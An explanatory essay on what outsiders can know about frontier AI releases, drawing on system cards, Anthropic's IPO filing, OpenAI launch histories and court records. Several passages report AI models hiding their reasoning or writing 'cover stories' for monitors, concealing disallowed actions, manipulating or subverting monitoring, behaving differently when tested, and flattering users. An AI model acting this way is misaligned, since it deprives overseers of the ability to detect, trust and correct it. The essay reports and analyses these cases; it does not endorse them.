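# How the public can assess the motives and risks behind releases of powerful AI systems

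## What do developers know at release that the public does not?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. Its developer is the company that trains it and decides whether and how to release it. To release a model is to make it available outside the company, through an app, a paid programming interface or downloadable weights (the file of numbers that training produces, which anyone with enough hardware can run). By release, the developer has worked with the model for weeks or months. It publishes part of what it has learned, mainly in a system card, which is its own report on the model's capabilities, tests, safeguards and risks. Some companies call this a model card. Everyone else relies on that report and whatever else becomes public, such as outside tests, legal filings, court records, incident reports and staff accounts.

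On 24 November 2026, the news site Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their employers can safely release their most powerful internal models. The article cites more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. They said that both companies have models far more powerful than any they have released, and that these models proved difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in tests. Researchers usually monitor a model by reading the step-by-step reasoning it writes before it answers, but the sources said the most advanced internal models sometimes hide that reasoning entirely or write a "cover story" for the monitors. Some insiders think researchers can fix this. Others want the companies to stop training new models, and several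 employees said they fear executives will choose profits over safety.

OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company has adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company may hold back "even when it costs us". The spokesperson also said Anthropic had delayed the first phase of training for a recent model to allow for more security. In the remarks Mills quotes, neither spokesperson confirmed or disputed the sources' account of the tests. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* adds that no executive answered the charge about profits and that the article names none of the employees.

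Having two dozen sources makes outright invention unlikely. But readers can't tell how many of them work at either company (some do not), how many ran the tests themselves rather than hearing about them from a colleague, or what share of the workforce "many" stands for. Ten people who sat through the same internal talk count as ten sources but provide roughly one piece of evidence. Worried people are also more likely to call a journalist than contented ones. Nobody outside the companies can tell which models failed, in which tests, or how often. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, responded that Americans deserve to hear from these employees directly. That is about the right request, because on-the-record testimony would let someone ask those questions.

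Other evidence supports parts of the story. In September OpenAI revealed an unreleased model more powerful than Astra, then its newest, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). In April Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview that it had seen rare instances of its models taking clearly disallowed actions and, even more rarely, seeming to obscure them. This is evidence of the kind of behaviour the sources described, but not that the models are "impossible to control", which depends on how often and how badly they misbehave. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips these models run on, has called such fears a distraction, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*, though he also said that the labs would have to shut down if their models proved unsafe.

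### From training to release

The sources were describing models that had not been released to the public, and developers learn a lot about a model before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides the process into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review between stages. Dividing it into more stages helps to show who knows what, and when.

During training, developers save and test checkpoints, which are copies of the model at successive points. They also keep versions that ordinary customers never use, such as a "helpful only" version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic says lacked all safeguards. A company learns from these copies how fast the model's abilities are growing, what it can do without safeguards, and which unwanted behaviours appeared and later faded. Outsiders normally see nothing at this stage and may not know that the model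 exists. The system card they read later is mostly about the final version, with occasional remarks on earlier ones.

Developers also know about internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it, which often starts before any release. Early signs in the training of Mythos Preview worried Anthropic enough that, for the first time, it held a 24-hour review of the model's behaviour before letting staff use it widely. That use began on 24 February 2026, and the public read about it in April.

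Developers use their models for real work internally, which turns up problems that tests miss. OpenAI's employees can let a model reach the wider internet and the company's Slack messages, code and infrastructure, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news summary of the company's policy. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of one model exposed failures that existing tests had not captured, and that the company paused access while it built new tests and safeguards. Outsiders know about these failures because OpenAI chose to publish them.

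Some models are never released. Anthropic's staff used "Model 2" heavily for coding and generating data, but the company had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), which cited a risk report that Anthropic published in August. Deciding against release therefore does not end the risk. OpenAI acknowledged the same month, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, that the dangers of developing and testing models internally grow with the models' abilities.

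Developers also run evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. They have every score, including odd results and scores from runs they decided to repeat. Third-party evaluators, organisations outside the developer that test its models or review its safety claims, see some of the results. Embedded evaluators, who work inside the developer with access to internal models, records and staff, can see more. The public sees only a selection of the results. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that published material rarely gives the exact test conditions or lets a reader tell whether the company "softened or withheld" bad findings.

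A small group decides whether to release a model. Anthropic and OpenAI each publish a safety framework that sets capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards are due. At Anthropic, specialists write up their findings, colleagues comment, and an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final determination about risk. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group may review the case, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process. The people who decide know which objections colleagues raised and the consequences of a delay, while the public learns only the decision and the stated reasons.

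Outsiders can find it hard to check those reasons. Mythos Preview had a restricted release, in which a developer gives access only to selected customers, testers or governments. Anthropic said the model could find and exploit unknown security flaws in major operating systems and browsers, so it wanted defenders to have it first. In a footnote, it added that its safety framework had not required the restriction. The explanation may well be true, but the framework was the only published rule outsiders could have used to check the decision, and by Anthropic's own account the framework did not determine it.

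The form of release also determines what outsiders can test. They could read a long document about Mythos Preview but could not try the model. Anthropic later released a single model in two configurations, according to the system card that covers both. Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards that block tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. A small number of trusted partners can use Mythos 5, which has the relevant safeguards lifted. Outsiders who test Fable 5 for dangerous abilities are therefore largely measuring the safeguards. OpenAI similarly limited Astra's strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

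After release, a developer that runs the model on its own servers can look for patterns across all its users, such as attempted misuse, blocked requests, and failures that occur once in a million conversations. Each user sees only their own account, and everyone else has to wait for incident reports, which may come late or not at all. When the weights are downloadable, other people can run the model on their own machines, where the developer can't monitor it either.

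### Withheld, unverifiable and unknown

It is tempting to lump all of this together as secrecy, but only part of it is.

Developers withhold some of what they know about a model's risks. Anthropic, for example, redacted parts of its published risk report on Mythos Preview. Its technical staff could read the missing text, some outside reviewers were to receive it, and the company asked reviewers to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate. Brundage and colleagues, who want much more scrutiny of AI companies, accept that many details relevant to safety are legitimately confidential. An exact account of how to bypass a safeguard, for instance, would mostly help the people the safeguard is meant to stop. But readers can't tell from a redacted report whether a cut protects the public or the company.

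The company also publishes some facts that nobody outside it can verify. Mythos Preview improved on its predecessors by more than the earlier trend would suggest, which raised the question of whether AI had begun to speed up AI research. Anthropic said that the gains it could identify came from human research, and that it had interviewed the people involved to make sure. The online post *excerpts and notes on mythos model card* reproduces a passage in which Anthropic admits that this was its most direct evidence and also the evidence it was "least able to substantiate publicly". Readers have only the claim and a description of the method, so they must decide how far to trust Anthropic.

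Brundage and colleagues propose to deal with such claims through auditors who get deep, secure access to non-public information. Cotra, who works at the third-party evaluator METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is too early to talk about auditing, because what companies say about losing control of their models is too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. She would rather have evaluators and companies publish far more of the underlying evidence. The two positions conflict less than they seem to. An auditor could confirm that Anthropic held those interviews and that they went as described, but could not confirm that a risk is "very low" until somebody has said what observation would show it to be higher.

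Finally, even developers don't yet know some of the relevant facts. Cotra points out that there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control, and that a good score on a behavioural test may only mean that training taught the model to do well on that test. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, makes the results even less reliable because the model may behave differently in real use. In April, Anthropic acknowledged that Mythos Preview had reached the top of many of the company's most objective tests, so it had relied more on noisy trends and staff impressions, and that it was not confident it had found all the problems of this kind.

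Staff who work with a model every day can misjudge what it can do, too. In the first weeks of internal use, people at Anthropic credited Mythos Preview with several large research contributions, but *excerpts and notes on mythos model card* quotes the company's finding that these early claims did not hold up. Mills's sources were alarmed rather than enthusiastic, but their impressions could also be wrong.

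The distinction matters because companies can publish withheld facts and give independent outsiders access to check their claims, but unknowns need research or time. A critic who insists that the company "must know" whether its model is safe may be mistaking an open question for a secret. A company can also exploit this confusion by saying that nobody can be certain about something when it has relevant test results it would rather not show.

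### Why using a chatbot does not fill the gap

Someone who uses a chatbot for hundreds of hours learns whether its code runs, whether its summaries are accurate, and whether it is pleasant to deal with, but learns very little about its rare or severe failures.

Economists sort goods by when a buyer can judge their quality. A buyer can judge a chair before paying for it and a restaurant meal after eating it, but cannot judge a credence good even after using it. Car repair is the usual example, because the owner can tell that the car runs but not whether the mechanic had to replace the part. People can judge a chatbot's everyday usefulness by using it, but its safety is a credence good.

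Suppose, for illustration, that a model does something seriously harmful in one conversation out of a million. If *p* is the chance of failure in one conversation, the chance of at least one failure in *n* conversations is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Someone who has ten conversations a day for a year (*n* = 3,650) has about a 0.4 percent chance of seeing a failure. If ten million people use the model at that rate, it fails about 36,500 times that year, yet nearly all users would honestly report that it had always been fine. To be 95 percent sure that the true rate was below one in a million, a tester would need about three million conversations without a failure.

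That calculation overstates what a user can detect, because it treats failures as random. The worst failures may appear only when a skilled attacker provokes them, a task runs unattended for days, or someone asks a question that an ordinary person never would. The harm may also fall on someone other than the user. A hospital hit by a cyberattack may never find out that a chatbot helped write the code. Buyers of other credence goods rely on inspectors and auditors for this reason, and Brundage and colleagues observe that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains.

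### Motive and risk

It is easy to confuse the motive for a release (why the company released this model now, in this form) with its risk (what could happen as a result).

Suppose a developer gives away the weights of a model that speeds up vaccine research, because its founders want poor countries to have it. The same weights, which nobody can recall, also help someone make a pathogen. A rival releases a cheaper but no more capable version of its customer-service model to raise its quarterly revenue. The first release is more dangerous, even though the developer's motive was more generous.

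Tests and incident records bear on risk, but evidence of motive has to come from things like timing, internal messages and financial filings. These filings include the S-1, the registration statement a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. An incentive alone proves little about motive. Axios described OpenAI and Anthropic in early September as trying to convince investors that their businesses were sound while assuring governments that their models did not pose unacceptable risks. This gave both companies reasons to release models and reasons to look careful.

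Critics have accused Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of exaggerating AI's dangers to help his business. In November 2025 he replied, in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, that his concerns were genuine, that people could already verify some of them, and that others would depend on the future. Events may prove him right about the dangers, but they cannot show why he spoke about them when he did.

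Mills's sources made claims about both risks and motives, and the two deserve different weight. A researcher who watched a model get out of its test environment would be a good witness to risk if the public could question her. But her fear that executives will choose profits over safety is a prediction about other people's decisions, and she may know no more about their reasons than an attentive outsider does.

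## Why do companies release powerful systems, and what is the evidence?

Companies explain their releases at length, but outsiders can seldom infer the motive from the release itself. A company that wants to help people and one that wants to make money will both usually release a useful model. A reader who starts with some odds between the two motives should revise them like this:

odds after the release = odds before × P(release | public benefit) ÷ P(release | profit)

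If a company devoted to public benefit would release the model nine times out of ten, and a company devoted to profit would release it nineteen times out of twenty, the ratio of the two probabilities is about 0.95, so the release is almost no evidence of which motive the company has. Decisions in which the two motives favor different choices are better evidence, as are things people wrote when they did not expect the public to read them.

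### The reasons companies give

OpenAI calls its approach "iterative deployment". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, argued in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) that people and governments adapt better to a series of gradually stronger systems than to one sudden jump. He also argued that developers need "a tight feedback loop of rapid learning and careful iteration". OpenAI added in *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) that laboratory testing cannot reveal every way people will use or abuse a system.

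The argument that companies release systems to learn from their use works well for failures that are common and easy to repair, because millions of users will find gaps in the safeguards much faster than a few hundred testers. It is weaker for rare, severe failures, because the company learns about them when they harm someone. It also doesn't explain why a company launched to everybody if a trial with 50,000 volunteers would have taught it most of what it needed to know.

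OpenAI also says that it wants to spread the benefits of AI. When it brought GPT-4o to free users in May 2024, Altman wrote on his blog that offering capable tools for free, or at a great price, was a key part of the company's mission. He added that OpenAI was a business and would find plenty of things to charge for. These later included advertising. According to The New Republic, the OpenAI researcher Zoë Hitzig quit in February 2026 over ads in the free version, which she thought might lead the company to optimise for engagement as social media companies had done. Free access helps people who can't pay, and it also gives OpenAI a larger audience for ads.

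Anthropic argues that if powerful AI is coming anyway, developers who care about safety should be at the frontier. It calls this strategy a "calculated bet" in the constitution it published in January 2026, which describes how it wants its Claude models to behave. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* reported in 2023 that Anthropic also thought serious safety research required advanced models. At the time, Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger was trying to build a deliberately deceptive version of Claude to find out which training methods would remove the deception.

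But that is only a reason to build frontier models, since a company could do Hubinger's experiment without selling anything. The case for releasing them depends on money and influence. According to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025), Dario Amodei has argued that businesses want models they can understand and control, and that safety therefore helps sales. Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* describes his hope that a bigger Anthropic will be able to steer the rest of the industry.

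This argument may be sincere, and even right, but it has no obvious stopping point. Any developer can say its rivals are less careful, and OpenAI's founders had a similar worry about Google when they started. The argument also makes commercial success part of the safety plan, so outsiders can't use commercial behaviour to tell whether the company has abandoned the plan. Anthropic could make its bet easier to judge by stating in advance what would show that the bet was failing.

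Meta and the Chinese developer DeepSeek have given openness as a reason for releasing downloadable weights. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024) that open models would spread power more widely and let more people find flaws. He also acknowledged that openness served Meta, which didn't want to depend on a competitor's closed system and didn't make its money by selling access to models. Readers could infer that Meta might become less open if its business changed. In *Personal Superintelligence* (2025), Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced.

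DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that openness was more a matter of culture than of commerce, and that it earned a company respect and attracted talented people. OpenAI's founders had also seen that openness helped with recruitment. In a 2016 email that OpenAI later published, its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, wrote that the company should become less open as it got closer to building powerful AI, but that sharing everything was the right strategy in the meantime "for recruitment purposes". He didn't say recruitment was the only reason, but OpenAI's public announcements had not dwelt on it.

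### What companies gain

The most direct gain from a release is revenue. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* reports that Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier, and that most customers pay based on how much they use the models. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that more than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old.

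That figure overstates what a delay would cost. Customers switch when a new model appears, so some of its revenue is money they would otherwise have spent on the old one. The loss from a delay depends on how many customers would leave for a competitor, and Yeni Şafak gives some reasons to think many might. None of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has kept the market lead for long, downloadable models trail closed ones by only about four months, and Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models by 20 percent in September after OpenAI made a much larger cut in July.

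Companies also gain data from users' conversations, which they can use to learn what people want, find where a model fails, and train the next model. In 2025, Anthropic began training on consumers' conversations unless they opted out. OpenAI publicly gives this kind of learning as a reason for release, and the data is also a commercial asset that a competitor without users can't easily copy.

Successful products also help companies raise money. Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street* lists Anthropic's funding rounds alongside its products. The company's valuation rose from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to $965 billion in May 2026, while it released a coding tool and a series of new models. This timing doesn't prove that any particular release caused the increase, and investors sometimes pay for promise alone. Safe Superintelligence, which Sutskever founded after leaving OpenAI,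 reached a valuation of $32 billion in 2025 without selling a product.

Developers spend most of the money they raise on computing power. Muppidi and Hirsch (2026), in *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement*, cite a total of up to $807 billion in Anthropic's contracts for computing power and infrastructure, some of which it can cancel. But the company also had about $132 billion in cash and easily sold investments at the end of June, and its operating loss for the half-year was only $693 million, so it could have afforded to postpone a release by a few months. The pressure to release comes more from the next decade's bills and the fear of falling behind than from a shortage of cash in 2026.

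### What Anthropic told investors

Many of these figures come from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on 26 October before first selling its shares to the public in an initial public offering (IPO). The filing deserves more weight than a blog post because investors can sue over it. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought the shares can recover losses if the statement got an important fact wrong or was misleading because it left one out. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks selling the shares can defend themselves by showing that they investigated properly, but the company has almost no defence. Section 11 applies to the version in force when the registration takes effect, and Anthropic could still amend the October version.

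The threat of a lawsuit deters some misleading statements to investors more than others. It is easy to sue over a false revenue figure but harder to sue over a statement that begins "we believe." Under the Supreme Court's 2015 *Omnicare* decision, an investor challenging such a statement must usually show that the speaker did not hold the belief or misled investors by leaving out facts about its basis. Courts tend to dismiss claims over vague self-praise, reasoning that no sensible investor relies on it.

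In their letter to shareholders, the founders call Anthropic "a deeply values-driven organization", founded largely to help the world gain AI's benefits and avoid its dangers, as quoted in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Elsewhere the company promises a "different approach from that of a typical company", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. These phrases show how the founders want investors to see them. A court could not easily find such phrases false, so the legal liability adds little to their value as evidence of motive.

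The Irish Times' *AI firm Anthropic begins countdown to IPO with prospectus filing* (2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that its models "have become better able to circumvent" systems meant to keep them acting as intended. The company adds that it has documented cases of models manipulating or subverting its monitoring. This admission is better evidence about risk than the founders' general remarks about danger, because lawyers could demand those records in a lawsuit and the admission does not help sell shares.

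#### Release decisions and competition

In its prospectus, Anthropic also acknowledges that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" relative to competitors without similar constraints. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* reports that the company also warns that using AI to speed up its own research may make its models advance faster than its safety work. The filing mentions a training delay over security, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. This is apparently the delay that Anthropic's spokesperson described to Axios. It shows that the company will accept some disadvantage for the sake of security, but outsiders can't tell how much because they don't know how long the delay lasted or whether a competitor was close behind.

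*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) is a commentary by a blogger who follows AI companies closely. He reads the filing as showing that Anthropic is less willing to sacrifice growth than its public image suggests. By his account, the core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals if it fails at this. He concludes that the company will accept embedded evaluators unilaterally but will slow down only as part of an industry-wide arrangement.

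Amodei sounded firmer on 19 November, the first day of trading. He promised at the Nasdaq exchange that Anthropic would "pace the training and deployment of AI systems" for as long as it took to be confident of their safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026). The two positions may be compatible, since a company can wait until its own model is safe without agreeing to an industry-wide slowdown. But if Mowshowitz has read the filing correctly, the narrower commitment, which Anthropic's lawyers had to approve, is the better starting point for predicting what the company will do.

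#### Ordinary users as a sales channel

In the prospectus, Anthropic calls individual users a "powerful top-of-funnel engine". A sales funnel is the path from first hearing about a product to paying for it. People try Claude on their own, like it and recommend it at work, and their employer eventually buys it for a team or the whole organisation. The New Republic points out that Dropbox, Slack and Zoom described their free versions similarly in their own filings.

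This isn't sinister, but it changes how to read a cheap or free release. Revenue from individual subscriptions is only part of what Anthropic expects to gain, so a free version that loses money isn't necessarily a gift. The company also concedes that the effects of regular use on mental health, cognitive development and social behaviour "are not yet fully understood", and that it may discover new capabilities only after deploying a model. The New Republic concludes that consumers are test subjects in a public health experiment. That is too strong if it implies that Anthropic designed the release as an experiment on them, but it is accurate in a looser sense, because the company expects to learn from them and has told investors that the results could be bad.

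#### Why the list of risks is so long

Risk factors take up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's IPO filing. Boston 25 News reports that they take up 38 of more than 250 pages in the filing of Anthropic's rival SpaceX. Jay Ritter, who studies IPOs at the University of Florida, says long lists of risks are common, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

The law encourages companies to list many risks. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires a company to discuss the material factors that make an investment speculative or risky. Warning about something that never happens does the company little harm, but leaving out something that does happen can bring a lawsuit. Specific warnings can also protect the company if an optimistic forecast turns out wrong. Lawyers therefore include nearly every risk they can think of. The SEC has tried to restrain them,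 and since 2020 it has required companies to add a short summary if their risk section exceeds 15 pages.

Anthropic had another reason to mention the worst outcomes in its prospectus. Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). If the prospectus had left the subject out, investors who sued after a serious accident would have quoted him.

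When Anthropic warns that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", readers can infer that the company and its lawyers thought it unwise to omit the warning, but not how likely such harm is or how much it worries the people who approve releases. The number of pages about risks is even less informative, because a company could add pages by repeating the same hazards.

Companies' statements to investors about what has already happened are stronger evidence than their statements about what could happen. In 2023 a federal appeals court allowed investors to sue Facebook for describing the misuse of user data as something that could happen when it already had. Companies have since had good reason to check whether the risks they call possible have already occurred. Anthropic tells investors that attackers have already used AI in high-profile cyberattacks. It also acknowledges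 that concern about existential risk exists "within our organization", as Nolan notes. This fits Mills's report that many employees are worried, though Anthropic does not say how many are or whether their concern is about a particular model.

#### Whose risks?

Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that the filing covers harms only as risks to Anthropic. If a model helped someone attack a hospital, the filing would treat the attack as a source of lawsuits and damage to the company's reputation, and would account for patients only indirectly. Chakravorti, a business dean at Tufts University who keeps a register of 103 AI risks, found one passing mention of people relying too heavily on AI and none of workers losing their skills to it. He proposes a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", to tell the public who bears the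 harms and what has worked to reduce them.

Chakravorti is right about what Anthropic's S-1 prospectus leaves out, but some of his examples don't fit the company well. One is a Dutch fraud-detection algorithm that wrongly flagged people. Anthropic had nothing to do with it, and an S-1 is meant to inform potential investors, so the prospectus would hardly discuss it. His better argument is that Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' interests with the public's. Delaware law already requires it to report periodically on how it has served the people its conduct affects. Chakravorti complains that Anthropic's reports describe effort rather than results, and stricter reporting would come closer to what he wants.

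Mowshowitz finds that the filing mentions extinction only briefly, treats misbehaving models mostly as an ordinary business problem, and plays down the danger. Other critics have nearly the opposite complaint, because they think Anthropic advertises doom to look responsible. Both complaints could be fair, since a company can use danger to make its mission seem important and then describe that danger mildly enough not to frighten shareholders.

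Still, the S-1 filing gave the public new information. Anthropic had to disclose its losses, its dependence on a few customers, its voting arrangements and its computing contracts, including details it might have preferred to keep private. Anyone can read the filing for free. Brian Mulberry of Zacks Investment Management told Boston 25 News that this openness is one of the strengths of American capital markets. That is a fair defence of the S-1 as a financial document, and the public can learn more about Anthropic's incentives from the filing than from anything the company had published voluntarily.

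### Three OpenAI decisions

OpenAI has not published an S-1, but much evidence about three of its releases has become public, and it varies in quality. A company has little reason to invent an admission that hurts its own interests. Witnesses can be prosecuted for lying under oath, though honest ones can misremember. An allegation in a lawsuit is one side's claim and may not have been tested yet. The value of a press report depends on its sources, whom readers usually can't question.

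#### ChatGPT, November 2022

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Its announcement, *Introducing ChatGPT*, called the launch a research preview and said the company wanted to get users' feedback and learn about the system's strengths and weaknesses.

Kevin Roose of the New York Times reported in *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race* (2023) that OpenAI staff were told in mid-November 2022 to release a chatbot quickly. Executives worried that competitors would release their own chatbots before OpenAI's next model, GPT-4, was ready. They also thought that feedback on an older model would help them improve GPT-4. On Roose's account, then, OpenAI did want feedback, as it said publicly, but its announcement left out the competition.

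Helen Toner, who was on the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI when the company released ChatGPT, said in May 2024 that the board had received no advance notice of the release. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," she said on the TED AI Show, a podcast. She was well placed to know what the board had heard, though she was not speaking under oath. She had also voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023, so she had an interest in how people saw that decision. Altman replied that he significantly disagreed with her recollection of events.

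OpenAI may have failed to tell the board about ChatGPT because it thought the release was minor, rather than to hide it. Developers had already been using closely related models for months, and OpenAI's staff expected a modest launch. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI* (2023), in The Atlantic, that the highest guess in an office betting pool was 100,000 users in the first week. ChatGPT passed a million in five days. Whatever the reason for the omission, if Toner is right, the board, whose duty was to humanity rather than to investors, had no say in the release that started the commercial race.

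#### GPT-4o, May 2024

OpenAI announced GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. In *Hello GPT-4o*, the company said that more than 70 outside experts had helped look for risks. It released text and image features first and held back most of the new audio features for further safety work.

Two months later, the Washington Post published *OpenAI promised to make its AI safe. Employees say it 'failed' its first test* (2024). In it, anonymous sources said managers had pressed the safety team to finish a new set of tests in about a week to meet the launch date. One of them said the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. OpenAI's spokesperson denied that the company had cut corners but conceded that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the team that ran the tests, also anonymous, said the time had been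 sufficient but this was not the best way to do the testing.

That last source makes the report more believable, because someone defending the tests confirmed that they took about a week. The sources and the company disagreed over whether that was enough. Jan Leike, who had led a safety team and resigned the week of the launch, wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", but he was describing several years at the company and did not single out GPT-4o.

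In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI in California. They allege that Altman brought the launch forward to beat Google, that this squeezed months of planned safety testing into one week, and that he personally overruled staff who wanted more time. OpenAI has denied responsibility for Adam's death.

The complaint alleges that Altman overruled his staff, which would be serious evidence of motive if a witness confirmed it under oath. The complaint also quotes the employee's remark about the launch party from the press, so the lawsuit and the newspaper are not two independent sources for the rushed tests. Internal calendars and messages could show when OpenAI chose the release date and why.

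#### The withdrawn update, April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and Altman announced that the company had improved the model's intelligence and personality. Users soon found that it flattered them and agreed with almost anything, including bad plans. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

OpenAI explained the mistake in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It had added a training signal based on whether users gave an answer a thumbs up or a thumbs down. People tend to like answers that agree with them, and the new signal weakened another signal that had kept flattery in check. The model did well in standard tests and in trials with a small share of users. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test specifically for flattery. It released the model because of the positive results and later called that decision "the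 wrong call".

In this detailed admission, OpenAI volunteered that its own testers had doubts, which outsiders would have found very hard to discover. However, it did not publish the figures or say who decided, what the testers wrote, or whether anyone argued for waiting.

*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Kashmir Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries, New York Times, 2025) reported that people who received the flattering version in trials were more likely to come back every day. If so, the flattery that was bad for some users also improved a measure that the business cared about. By relying on that measure, OpenAI could have released a flattering model without anyone there wanting one.

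### What *Musk v. OpenAI* added

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor, sued the company and its leaders in 2024. He alleged that they had taken his donations for a charity and then turned the charity into a business that enriched them. The case made private papers and sworn testimony public.

The best-known document is a diary kept by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. In 2017, while the founders were arguing over whether to create a for-profit company, he wrote, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" At the trial in spring 2026, he testified that his stake was worth close to $30 billion. OpenAI replied that Musk's lawyers had quoted the diary selectively and that Musk himself had wanted a for-profit company under his control. Brockman also wrote about his obligations, worrying in another entry that it would be wrong to convert the organisation without Musk.

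An email from September 2017 better shows how hard motives are to judge. Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk and Altman, telling Musk that they feared giving him too much control. OpenAI was founded to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), or human-level AI, but after working with Altman for nearly two years, they still had to ask him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?"

In May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted its finding. OpenAI won, but the verdict did not settle whether its leaders had acted for the mission or for money. The most personal documents date from years before ChatGPT. They show that the founders were thinking about money and control early on, but they can't establish why OpenAI released a particular model in 2022 or 2024.

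### Why motives are mixed

News reports give two explanations for OpenAI's decision not to sell shares to the public in 2026. Saini and Wang report in *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs* that Altman cited AI safety and called even a 10 percent risk of human extinction by the end of the decade "unacceptable". Yeni Şafak reports that OpenAI wanted to see first how the market received Anthropic. Both could be true, and waiting until 2027 would serve either purpose.

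Personal wealth is equally ambiguous evidence of motive. The Los Angeles Times reports that Amodei's fortune rose from just over $14 billion before the IPO to $22.7 billion by the end of the first afternoon. He and his co-founders have pledged to give 80 percent of their shares to philanthropy, but the pledge is voluntary, so it is weaker evidence than a completed gift. Even founders who keep such a pledge have a reason to want more money, since they could then give more away.

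The motives of Anthropic's founders are especially important because outside shareholders can't outvote them. The founders jointly hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose five members have no financial stake can elect a majority of the board, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company* (Tangermann, 2026) still predicts that the company will now answer first to its shareholders, but it also quotes Ann Lipton, a law professor, who says that outsiders either trust the founders and the trust to balance society's interests or they don't. Shareholders can still sell their shares, and a falling price would make it harder for Anthropic to raise money and would reduce its staff's pay.

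Investors' interests also differ. Google and Amazon own part of Anthropic, supply its computing power and resell its models, so they can earn money when people use a new model even if their shares don't rise in value. A pension fund that owns stock gains only if the company becomes more valuable.

The staff are divided as well. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a company with true believers, people hoping to profit from the IPO, and effective altruists, whose movement tries to do the most good it can with its time and money. Some people probably belong to all of these groups. An engineer may want to see a year's work reach the public, own shares that will rise if it does, and still worry about what the model might do.

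All these people can support the same release for different reasons, and one person can have several. The OpenAI executives who rushed out ChatGPT in 2022 wanted to get feedback for their next model and get ahead of competitors, and they might not have been able to say which mattered more.

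## When a company holds a model back, is it caution or promotion?

Developers sometimes postpone a model, restrict it to a few customers or stop training it, and they usually cite safety. That explanation also advertises the model, since calling it too dangerous to sell implies that it is powerful. Outsiders must decide how much to believe a developer that knows more than they do and benefits from being believed. Economists have studied this problem since the 1970s.

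### Cheap talk and costly signals

Cheap talk is a statement that the speaker can make as easily when it is false as when it is true. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models how much such statements can convey. A sender knows a fact and reports on it to a receiver, who then chooses an action. If both know that the sender prefers a somewhat different action from the one that suits the receiver, the sender can credibly report only a range that contains the fact. The report can be more informative when the two want similar things.

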